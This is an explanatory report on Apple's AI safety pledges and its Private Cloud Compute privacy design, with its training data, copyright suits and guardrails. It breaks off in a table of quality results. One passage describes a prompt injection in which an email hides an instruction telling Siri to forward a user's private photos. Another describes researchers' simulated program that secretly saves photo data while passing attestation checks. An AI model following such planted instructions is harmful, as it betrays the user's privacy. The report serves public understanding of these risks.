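# Apple and AI: its safety commitments, privacy design and dealings with regulators

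## What Apple has promised about AI and who checks it

In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its name for the generative AI features in the operating systems of its phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. On June 8, 2026, it announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant. In its launch statement, Apple (2026) said the assistant can search a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, look things up on the web and act inside apps, such as by drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. Its models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see or keep the data.

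Apple released the year's major software updates on September 14 and added more languages to Siri AI on October 26. At the June announcement, Apple said that all customers in China would have to wait, as would owners of iPhones and iPads in the European Union, where Apple is in dispute with regulators over competition rules.

Apple earns most of its money from devices, and AI is one more reason to buy them, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn theirs from access to the most capable models they can build. AP (2026) reported the June launch as an attempt to catch up with rivals, with an emphasis on privacy and everyday use. Apple is an odd case in arguments about AI safety because most public pledges concern the dangers of the most powerful models, and Apple's models are not among them. But an assistant that can read a person's messages and operate their apps usually has access to far more of their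 life than a chatbot in a browser tab.

John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive in 2026. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) summarized a Wired profile that presented Apple's choice of Ternus, a product specialist, as a choice for continuity. Apple's stated position on AI has been fairly continuous too. Under Cook, Apple (2024) told shareholders in its proxy statement that "privacy is a fundamental human right" and that companies should think through the consequences of a technology before releasing it. Ternus has applied the same caution to particular features. In an interview reported in *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026), he said that Siri AI is an assistant, "not designed to be your friend", and should resist attempts to form a relationship with it. In November, AppleInsider's *Siri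 AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but only once Apple can be sure that users understand the risks.

These are statements of intent, and no outsider can hold Apple to them. Apple has also signed on to three outside efforts, which at least have texts and membership lists.

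### The Partnership on AI and the NIST consortium

Apple joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, academics and campaign groups draft shared guidance, in 2017. The partnership cannot inspect or punish its members, so joining commits Apple to little more than taking part. There is little public evidence of how much it has done so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed companies' cooperation with industry peers on technical standards. It credited Google in that category for its work on the partnership's framework for AI-generated media, but found nothing from Apple. The change of US administration in 2025 did not directly affect the partnership, which is a private body.

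Apple also belongs to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, set up as a forum for companies and researchers. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues examined are members. The researchers gave each company credit for joining but none for what happens in the consortium, because they found no evidence that members use it to exchange sensitive information about risks or to tell the government anything they have not already published. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further, each signing a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute that gave government testers direct access to its models. The study found no such arrangement at Apple. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

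### The White House commitments

Apple made its most detailed promise on July 26, 2024, when it signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments for AI companies. Fifteen other companies had signed in 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the administration said Apple's signature helped make the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments* (2024) noted experts' concerns that the pledges lacked enforcement.

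Doubts about the White House AI commitments were fair, because breaking them carries no penalty and the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. Signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025 but did not undo the company pledges, so Apple's still formally stands.

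No official body monitors the commitments, so the closest thing to an audit is the study by Wang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. For evidence, they used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about 76% of the scores; the whole team settled the rest. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points out of 30. The average was 53.3%, and OpenAI came first with 83.3%.

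| Commitment | Apple's points | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by red teams | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Vulnerability reporting | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Content marking | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Beneficial uses and education | 0 of 3 | 35% |

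A red team deliberately attacks a model to find how it fails. Apple's 2024 technical report describes manual and automated red-teaming with people from inside and outside the company. This earned Apple no points because the report does not name the risks the testers looked for, and the commitment lists several: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, the effects of giving a model tools, and bias. Apple's only point for information sharing came from the NIST consortium.

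Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The researchers found nothing from Apple on how it protects its weights, and they noted that Private Cloud Compute does not address the problem. Apple scored zero on this measure, as did ten other companies, though companies have some reason to keep their security measures private. Apple does pay outsiders who report security flaws, and it had extended that program to Private Cloud Compute. But the researchers found that the program did not cover the AI systems themselves, so Apple advertised no reward for discovering how to make one of its models behave dangerously.

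Apple stands out most on content marking, the commitment to label or watermark AI-generated images and audio so that people can tell where they came from. Eight of the 16 companies made models that produce images or audio, and Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero. It had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so by the end of 2024. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets the main industry standard for such labels. Apple and Stability AI did not.

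A company that shares information or guards its weights without telling anyone will get an unfairly low score in a study of public documents. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires publication, so not publishing is itself a shortfall there. Apple got its one point for describing what its models can do. It did not set out their limitations, the uses they suit, or the results of its red-teaming, and it was the only one of the 16 companies that did not list inappropriate uses.

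Apple did best on research into societal risks, earning one point for its published work on AI safety and another for its privacy research and Private Cloud Compute. It has a Responsible AI team but had not explained what authority that team holds, and the researchers found no relevant evidence on protecting children. The last commitment covers public education and research on problems such as disease and climate change. The researchers noted that Apple's Developer Academy teaches AI but does not aim its courses at workers in general or the wider public. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

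Apple's exact score of 13.3% is open to argument. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15. The rubric also gave all four content-marking points to companies that make no image or audio models, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, because they had nothing to mark. The researchers also withheld the point for reporting safety evaluations from Apple, even though they noted that it reports some, including how its models respond to hostile prompts. (They refused Cohere and IBM the same point because those companies' evaluations left out severe risks such as weapons.) With all five of those points, Apple would have scored 30% and still come last, behind the next-lowest companies at 36.7%. The score dates from the end of 2024, and Apple has released two more generations of models since then.

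### Pledges Apple did not sign

Other governments have run similar exercises, and Apple has mostly stayed out of them. Wang and colleagues list the 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Apple is not on the list, which includes Samsung, Apple's closest rival in phones, as well as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The EU created the AI Pact to encourage companies to prepare early for the AI Act, its main AI law. Signatories make non-binding promises to adopt a governance strategy, identify which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk under the law, and teach their staff about AI. More than 230 companies have signed, and the European Commission's list includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Samsung, but not Apple. Meta and Anthropic are also missing, so we can't conclude much from Apple's absence alone.

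The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more substance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it is a voluntary tool that helps developers meet their legal duties on safety, transparency and copyright. Apple was not among the first signatories, which the Commission named in August 2025. Developers that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

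The Seoul commitments center on the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what result would make it add safeguards or stop. None of the Apple documents that Wang and colleagues cite is such a framework.

There is a reasonable case that Apple does not need one. It builds models for dictation, writing help, photo editing and similar features, and it trails the leading laboratories. If a stronger model from another company has already been tested for weapons knowledge, repeating the tests on a weaker one will rarely reveal anything new. The first version of the White House text, from July 2023, can support this view because it covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September 2023 version, however, covers models more powerful than the signatory's own current best, which would include each new flagship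 that Apple builds. Wang and colleagues are themselves skeptical of asking the same things of companies with such different businesses.

The argument has become weaker since Apple signed. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reported that Apple formed a multi-year partnership with Google in January 2026 to use technology from Google's Gemini models in Siri, so it is out of date to describe Apple as a company with only small models of its own. Google already tests Gemini, but Apple decides what Siri may do on an iPhone, and this is the more pressing risk. Siri AI reads incoming messages and can act in other apps, so an email could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's private photos. Whether Siri follows that instruction depends on which permissions Apple has given it and when it has to ask first, and hardly at all on how much the model knows about chemistry. The White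 House list of risks already includes "the effects of system interaction and tool use".

Ternus evidently takes this risk seriously, given the decision to hold back agentic tools. But Ternus has described a judgment that Apple will make in private, by a test it has not specified. A framework modeled on those of the frontier laboratories would probably add little at Apple, but the company could fill a gap with a short public document on what Siri AI may do without asking and what evidence Apple wants before it widens that permission.

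### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders have tried to get Apple to disclose more about AI by putting proposals to its annual meeting. In 2023 index funds belonging to the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, asked Apple to report on how it uses AI in its business and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's lawyers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let the company leave the proposal off the ballot. They argued that AI is integral to virtually every Apple product, so its use is ordinary business for management to decide. SEC staff disagreed, writing in January 2024 that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" (SEC, 2024).

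Apple's board urged shareholders to vote against the proposal. In the proxy statement, Apple argued that its existing policies on human rights and privacy already dealt with the concerns, that a report on every use of AI would be far too broad and could reveal plans to competitors, and that the request was premature while regulators were still writing rules. The objection about breadth has some merit, since the proposal did not define AI. The objection about timing looks weak in hindsight, because six months later Apple signed the White House commitments, which include public reporting.

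Michael Forsythe, an Apple store employee who had helped start a union drive in Oklahoma City, read out the proposal at the February 2024 meeting. *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024) reports that the federation was worried about layoffs, customers' privacy and biased decisions against employees. The proposal failed, but Apple's official count shows that it won 37.5% of the votes for and against, more than any other shareholder proposal that day.

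The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) made the next attempt, asking for a report on where Apple gets the data for its AI. NLPC (2025) argued that Apple's AI projects called its privacy principles into question. The board replied that Apple "already provides all the information requested" on its AI data privacy practices, according to MacTech's *Several proposals nixed at the annual Apple shareholder meeting* (2025). Apple's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports 11.6% support for the proposal. A year earlier, the same group's proposal on privacy and human rights won less than 2%, so the sponsor probably explains a good part of the drop in support. The drop therefore isn't good evidence that investors lost interest in AI.

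In 2026, for the first time since 2023, Apple's shareholders had no AI proposal to vote on. Grogan-Fenn connects this with a change at the SEC, which announced in November 2025 that it would stop ruling on most company requests to exclude proposals. That left companies freer to exclude them without its approval. Tulipshare, a British shareholder group, had asked Apple to report on what AI and data centers would mean for its energy strategy. Apple objected that this was micromanagement, and the proposal never reached the ballot. The only shareholder proposal on the ballot requested an audit of Apple's ties to China and won 1.4% of the votes for and against, according to results Apple (2026) filed in February. Some investors have also sued Apple, accusing it in a June 2025 lawsuit of misleading them about how soon AI would reach Siri.

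## How Apple processes AI requests without keeping user data

Outsiders can check very little of what Apple has pledged about AI safety, but they can check more of its privacy design because Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that a phone sends data to a server only after verifying which software the server is running. They still have to trust Apple about parts of the design, and since June 2026 some of it has also depended on Google's hardware.

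### The path of a request

When someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email, the operating system first decides whether a model on the device can do the job. If so, the text never leaves the phone, which is the strongest protection Apple offers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, traced these decisions by reverse-engineering Apple's software. On a 2025 version of macOS, proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally, while requested summaries, tables and suggested email replies went to PCC. The system did not show users where a request was processed and had no setting to keep everything local. Those tests predate Siri AI, so which tasks run locally may have changed.

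If the summary needs a server, the request goes through the steps that Apple set out in June 2024 in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

1. The phone attaches a single-use token to show that it may use the service. Apple signs these tokens "blind", without seeing their serial numbers, so it can later confirm that a token is genuine but not whom it belongs to.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It does not know who is asking, because the traffic comes through a relay run by another company. The relay handles the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request.
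3. Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement with a digital fingerprint of all the code it is running. The phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log of approved releases. Apple can add to the log but cannot remove an entry without detection.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the user's data. Every restart also discards the encryption keys to the server's data volume, which makes anything left there by mistake unreadable.

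A messaging service can carry encrypted texts without reading them, but an AI model has to read the prompt. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review the security firm wrote the week Apple announced the system, discusses homomorphic encryption as an alternative. This method lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is still too slow for large models. Apple therefore had to protect the data while a server was reading it.

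### The attacks PCC is meant to stop

Apple set five requirements for PCC, each aimed at a way that ordinary cloud services can leak data.

| Requirement | Attack it blocks | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A thief or employee digs through data from past requests | Servers use the data only to answer, then delete it |
| Enforceable guarantees | Equipment around the server records private data, such as a load balancer that logs traffic while engineers fix a fault | Only the approved servers hold the keys |
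| No privileged runtime access | An administrator, or a criminal with an administrator's password, logs in and copies data | Servers have no remote login or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | An attacker takes over one server and steers a chosen person's requests to it | The relay and anonymous tokens hide who is asking |
| Verifiable transparency | Someone runs different software from the version that researchers inspected | Phones reject software that is not in the public log |

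Non-targetability means that an attacker should not be able to single out the requests of a particular person, such as a journalist or politician. Apple assumes that a very capable attacker might physically break into a server and read whatever it is processing, but that attacker would get only a small, arbitrary share of everyone's requests. Reaching a chosen person would take a much wider attack, which Apple would be more likely to notice.

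Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but they found weaknesses in the tokens. Each phone holds a longer-lived token that it uses to get batches of single-use ones. A hidden value connects the two kinds, so a server that has both could work out which requests came from the same device, but not whose device it is. Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request. The researchers also used "single-use" tokens between two and five times and mixed tokens from different Macs, which Apple's documentation implied its servers would reject. None of this exposed anyone's messages. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

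### The move into Google's data centers

PCC originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most demanding AI tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools, would run in Google Cloud. Google also helped build the models. Apple's servers remain in use alongside Google's, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*.

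Google's data centers use hardware from three companies in place of Apple silicon. NVIDIA graphics processors run the models, Intel processors isolate the work from the rest of the machine, and Google's Titan chip helps check that the machine starts up with the right software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, written for Google by Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), reports that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the underlying machines so that others could inspect it.

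Apple does not make these machines, so it added two safeguards. The first is an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, which should make it hard to add a tampered server without leaving a permanent record. The second applies to any component that could leak user data if compromised. Attestation for that component must rest on roots of trust, the hardware whose signatures all the other checks depend on, from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who stole one vendor's signing keys would still have to defeat the other vendor's root of trust.

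InfoQ quoted Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that Apple would have fought in court. An ordinary demand for records should produce little, because the design leaves Google with no stored requests to hand over. A secret order to tamper with the hardware would be a more serious threat. Using two roots of trust makes such tampering harder but not impossible.

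Not all of these protections were ready in June. Apple said the Google Cloud system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It also promised to publish all the software, update its security guide and give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Later that month, Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a report on a talk by Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, still described researcher access as yet to come.

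It is unclear whether Apple has delivered all this. Its security research blog had no newer post on PCC as of August 18. In November, *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) still relied on the June announcement for its account of the Google Cloud design. Apple may have finished the work without announcing it. But it released the software to the public on September 14, so people have been using the new system for almost three months, apparently without public confirmation that the full protections are in place.

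### What outsiders can check

Apple lets outsiders inspect far more of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) than cloud AI companies usually allow. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* invited anyone with a suitable Mac to download the server software, run it in a virtual machine and look for security flaws. Apple also released source code for some key components and offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious attacks.

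The offer has turned up at least one serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security firm Sentry, describes a bug in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the setup instructions could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's monitoring data. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder, as the person who found the bug. MITRE's public record of it, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), indicates that an attacker would have needed "a privileged network position" and that Apple has fixed the problem.

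Selmanaj found the bug in Apple's research environment, not on a live server, so publishing the software clearly helped. But one of the checks that could have stopped the attack was an empty function in the published code, which is less reassuring. Reporting such bugs may also have become slower. In August, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Apple had limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI-generated findings overwhelmed its reviewers.

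Inspection has other limits. As Dittmar and colleagues pointed out, researchers can't rebuild the server software from source code to confirm that it matches what Apple runs, so they have to examine compiled code. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so phones can trust new software before any outsider has seen it. A bad release would leave permanent evidence, but it could handle requests for three months before outsiders could find the problem.

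Trail of Bits praised the design but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple in effect owns the keys behind it. It also asked whether Apple would train models on Private Cloud Compute, since training leaves traces of the data in the model. Apple's rule that servers may use the data only to answer the request forbids such training, but attestation alone would not reveal whether Apple had broken the rule.

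Attestation identifies a program, but somebody still has to examine the program to learn what it does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this problem on a simulated system. They studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to certify that a photo came from an iPhone's camera. One of their two test programs only processed photos, while the other also secretly saved about 48 kilobytes of training data from each. Both passed the same checks because both were on the simulated list of approved software. The programs also returned identical images for all 27 test photos. Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a small version of each photo almost perfectly from the saved data. The researchers did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple secretly saves data this way.

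Apple has also commissioned a SOC 3 audit report from the accounting firm EY. The 2026 report concluded that Apple's controls worked effectively from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. The report covers only provisioning, the process by which Apple checks a new server's hardware and software before issuing the certificate that lets phones trust it. EY did not examine physical security at the outside companies that house some of the equipment, and it gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI. EY intends the report only for Apple, its business customers and members of a security research program, not for ordinary iPhone owners.

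### What PCC does not cover

PCC protects the data in a request but does nothing to make the answer true or safe. A server could pass every check, delete all the data and still return a summary that misstates the dose in a doctor's letter. When Dittmar and colleagues gave the model on PCC multiple-choice test questions, it sometimes chose several answers to a health or biology question, and on some physics and engineering questions it reasoned in a loop without answering.

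Requests to ChatGPT do not go through PCC. When Apple added the ChatGPT option in 2024, it said that the device would ask the user before sending a request. For people without a ChatGPT account, Apple hides their IP address, and OpenAI agreed not to store the requests or train on them. For people who sign in, OpenAI's own data policies apply, so it may keep the conversation and, depending on the settings, train on it. In either case, the device can't check what OpenAI's servers do, so users have to rely on OpenAI to keep its promises, as they would with most cloud services.

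### Learning from emails without reading them

Because Apple deletes requests, it can't study them to improve its models. It gets some of the information they would have provided through differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data so that Apple can learn totals but very little about any individual.

In April 2025, Apple described how it improves features such as email summaries without collecting users' emails. Apple first generates a large set of synthetic messages on everyday subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis. It then sends numerical representations of these messages to some of the devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails, picks the closest synthetic message and sends back a vote with random noise added. The emails stay on the device. Apple uses the synthetic messages with the most votes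 to improve its features.

A simplified example with one synthetic message shows why the noise does not ruin the result. Suppose Apple asks 10,000 devices whether this message is the closest match, and the true answer is yes for 2,000 of them. Each device secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the device gives the true answer. If it lands tails, the device flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the true answer is.

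- About 5,000 devices answer at random, which produces about 2,500 yeses.
- The other 5,000 tell the truth, which produces about 1,000 yeses.
- Apple receives about 3,500 yeses. It subtracts the 2,500 it expects from chance and doubles the remaining 1,000, which gives the right total of 2,000.

The estimate will typically be off by about 90 through chance, which hardly matters. But a yes from any one phone proves little, because about 2,000 of the 3,500 yeses come from phones whose true answer is no. The method needs many devices to be accurate. With 100 devices and 20 true matches, the typical error would be about 9, nearly half the number Apple wanted to measure.

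Apple's real system chooses among many messages and sets its own level of noise. Privacy depends on that level and on how many times a device answers, because noise also averages out over repeated answers from one person. In 2017, academic researchers reverse-engineered an earlier Apple system on the Mac and measured its privacy loss on the standard scale, where lower is better and the coin example scores about 1.1. Each item of data added 1 or 2, but the total could reach 16 in a day, which is weak protection. Apple disputed the finding.

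### Siri recordings and the photo-scanning plan

Apple asks customers, and the EU in their dispute, to trust its judgment on privacy, so its record is relevant. In July 2019, the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. A whistleblower said the contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often because Siri had switched on by mistake. Apple replied that human reviewers were needed to grade samples and make Siri more accurate, that they heard less than 1% of daily activations, and that the recordings were not linked to users' Apple IDs. Critics objected that Apple had not clearly told users that humans might listen. Users also can't meaningfully consent to a recording that starts by accident.

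Apple suspended the reviews and apologized that August. It stopped keeping recordings by default, asked users to opt in to any review and limited the listening to its own employees. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Some plaintiffs also believed that private conversations had led to targeted advertising, but Apple said it had never used Siri data for marketing. The affair is a good argument for PCC's approach, because in 2019 users had only Apple's policies to protect them and learned about the reviews from a whistleblower. PCC is meant to make that kind of collection technically impossible, or at least visible to anyone who inspects the software.

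The second case began in August 2021, when Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would compute a fingerprint of the image with a system called NeuralHash and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child-protection organizations. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could review the matching images and report the account. Apple argued that this was more private than scanning everyone's photos on its servers, because it would learn nothing about photos that did not match. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

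Child-safety groups welcomed the plan, but more than 90 civil society organizations asked Apple to abandon it. They feared that governments would force Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but users would have had little way to tell what image a new fingerprint in the database represented. Within weeks, researchers also produced different images with the same NeuralHash fingerprint, though Apple said it had further checks to catch such false matches.

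Apple paused its plan to scan users' photos for child sexual abuse images in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to mass surveillance, largely the same argument its critics had made. Campaigners for abuse victims countered that Apple had abandoned a workable way to find these images while they continued to circulate on its service. In December 2024, survivors sued Apple for failing to detect the images.

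## How Apple trains, tests and restricts its models

Private Cloud Compute protects the data people send to Apple's models. The models' behavior depends on their training data, the tests Apple ran and the filters it put around them. Outsiders can see much less of this than of the server software.

### The AFM 3 models and Google's part

The third generation of Apple Foundation Models, AFM 3, consists of five models, which Apple described in a June 2026 post. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it provides Siri's new voices and more accurate dictation on the most capable devices. The other three run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud handles most server tasks, and ADM 3 Cloud makes and edits images. AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the most demanding tasks and is the only one that runs in Google's data centers.

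Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". In a talk covered in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had refined the four models built for its own chips "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, added that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers.

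It is unclear how much of the models' starting point came from Google. When Apple and Google announced their partnership in January, they said that Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini. In its June post, Apple said that all five models grew from a common foundation, but not whether any Google model went into it. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) looked for traces of Google on a Mac without opening Apple's files, and found that AFM 3 Core Advanced splits text into units using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. This doesn't prove that Apple started from Google's weights, because Apple could have chosen the same vocabulary to make distillation easier.

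Apple should answer for how the models behave, however the work was split with Google. Apple chose which Gemini outputs to train on, did the later training, built the filters and sells the result under its own name. Google's safety tests are weak evidence of how safe AFM 3 is, because a distilled model can inherit its teacher's errors and biases without its refusals. Google may share the blame for a fault that began in Gemini, but someone who gets a dangerous answer from Siri can't trace it to Gemini.

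### Training data and the publishers' opt-out

Apple says it trains on publicly available information, data it licenses or buys, open-source data, data from dedicated studies and synthetic data generated by other models. It does not publish the proportions. In a court filing, Apple (2026) confirmed a license with the image library Shutterstock and said it had licensed data from publishers.

Apple also promises not to train its foundation models on "our users' private personal data or user interactions". In October, MacRumors reported on a setting in Apple TV test software that would let Apple "collect and use your text and audio interactions with Siri" to improve its foundation models. Asking permission is reasonable, and Apple might use the data only for testing. But if it trains on interactions that people agree to share, the promise as written will no longer be true.

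Much of the public data comes from Applebot, the crawler that has been copying web pages for Apple since about 2015. Those copies also help Siri and the Spotlight search tool find things, so a publisher that blocks Applebot entirely disappears from those features. Since June 2024, publishers have been able to opt out of training alone by listing the name Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers their instructions. Applebot still visits the site, but Apple agrees not to use the pages to train its generative models. By August 2024, about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 news sites in a count by the journalist Ben Welsh had opted out.

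Publishers could opt out only after Applebot had been crawling the web for about nine years. Apple acknowledges that it used Applebot data to train its foundation models and that it finished training the first generation before publishing a paper on them in July 2024. A publisher that opted out on the first possible day therefore had at most a few weeks to affect those models. Deleting a page from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Apple could leave the old copies out when it trains new models, and its policy suggests that it does, but nobody outside the company can check.

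Opting out through robots.txt also works only for people who control a website. A novelist whose book is on a pirate site, for example, cannot edit that site's robots.txt file.

### The copyright suits over books

Horror writer Grady Hendrix and fantasy author Jennifer Roberson sued Apple in September 2025, accusing it of using Books3, a dataset of pirated books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025). The court later merged their case with two others. The *Class Action Complaint* by Susana Martinez-Conde, filed in one of those two cases, also alleges that Apple trained on the ebooks it sells through Apple Books. It makes this claim "on information and belief", the usual legal wording when a plaintiff does not yet have direct proof.

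In its March 2026 response, Apple admitted that it had trained OpenELM, a research model that is not part of Apple Intelligence, on the "Books" portion of the public dataset RedPajama, and that RedPajama included a dataset sometimes known as Books3. It also admitted that the training data for some AFM models contained books or parts of books. It did not identify the books or their sources, and it said it did not know whether the plaintiffs' works were among them. Its main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a license.

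The authors suing Apple amended their complaint on November 2 to allege that it bought and scanned printed books. Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026), an article from a company that sells writing software, reports that the plaintiffs call the program Project Borders and date it to 2025. They allege that Apple found scanning cheaper than licensing ebooks. Apple has asked the court to keep the number of scans secret.

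Scanning may be the easiest part for Apple to defend. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train on books and scan printed copies it had bought, but that fair use did not cover its permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. So the pirated copies are probably Apple's greater legal risk, even if a court accepts the training. Another California judge ruled for Meta around the same time, but warned that AI-written books could harm the market for books written by people enough to defeat a fair-use defense. Apple's opponents also make that argument. Neither ruling binds the judge in Apple's case.

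A decision is at least a year away. Keller Rohrback, one of the authors' law firms, lists an April 30, 2027 deadline for gathering evidence and a December 3, 2027 hearing on motions that could decide the case without a trial. The court has not set a trial date. The authors want damages and the destruction of any infringing models.

Other plaintiffs have followed. YouTube creators accuse Apple of scraping millions of videos, though Apple argues that they sued under the wrong part of the law, as Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reports. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Apple and five other AI companies, and a judge told them to bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. A shareholder has also sued Apple's executives and directors, claiming that they knowingly built its AI on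 copyrighted material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

### From four principles to working safeguards

Apple has four Responsible AI principles:

- Empower users with intelligent tools, which includes respecting how people choose to use them.
- Represent our users, which includes avoiding stereotypes and systemic bias.
- Design with care, which means looking for possible misuse and harm at every stage.
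- Protect privacy.

These principles are too broad to settle how a model should respond to a particular request. Apple decides many such cases using its safety taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content its models should handle carefully. The 2024 version had 12 main categories, such as hate speech, illegal activities and graphic violence, divided into 51 subcategories. Apple has not published the full list for AFM 3.

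Apple first filters profanity, unsafe material and some kinds of personal information out of the training data. After pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of text, Apple trains it further on how to respond to sensitive requests in several languages. It then adds separate guardrail models, with versions for particular languages, to screen for harmful content. Native speakers help refine the red teams' attacks for each region, which matters because a translated list of English slurs would miss local insults and coded phrases.

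Simon found independent signs of the guardrails on a Mac. A separate safety process held two models of 300 million parameters each, one to classify content and one to check images. In the system log, Simon also found references to a text sanitizer and a list of forbidden output tokens. Because the safety models are separate, Apple can update them without retraining the main model. These observations show that the filters exist, but not how often they miss harmful content or block harmless content.

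Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. Its acceptable-use requirements forbid developers to break the law, bypass the guardrails or use the model to provide regulated medical, legal or financial services. When the guardrails block a request, the app receives an error. Developers can loosen the filters for tasks that rework existing text, since an app that summarizes news has to process violent stories. In 2024, Wang and colleagues could not find any list of inappropriate uses from Apple, a gap that these rules partly fill.

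Enforcement is easiest in the App Store, where Apple reviews each app. It is harder on a Mac, where, as Simon notes, any script can call the model with a short command. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page now describes a way for developers to integrate "any large language model", and Apple's safety training does not apply to models built by other companies.

### What Apple measures and what it publishes

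Apple's June post has plenty of figures on quality. Apple's own graders compared pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Preferred AFM 3 | Preferred the older system | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
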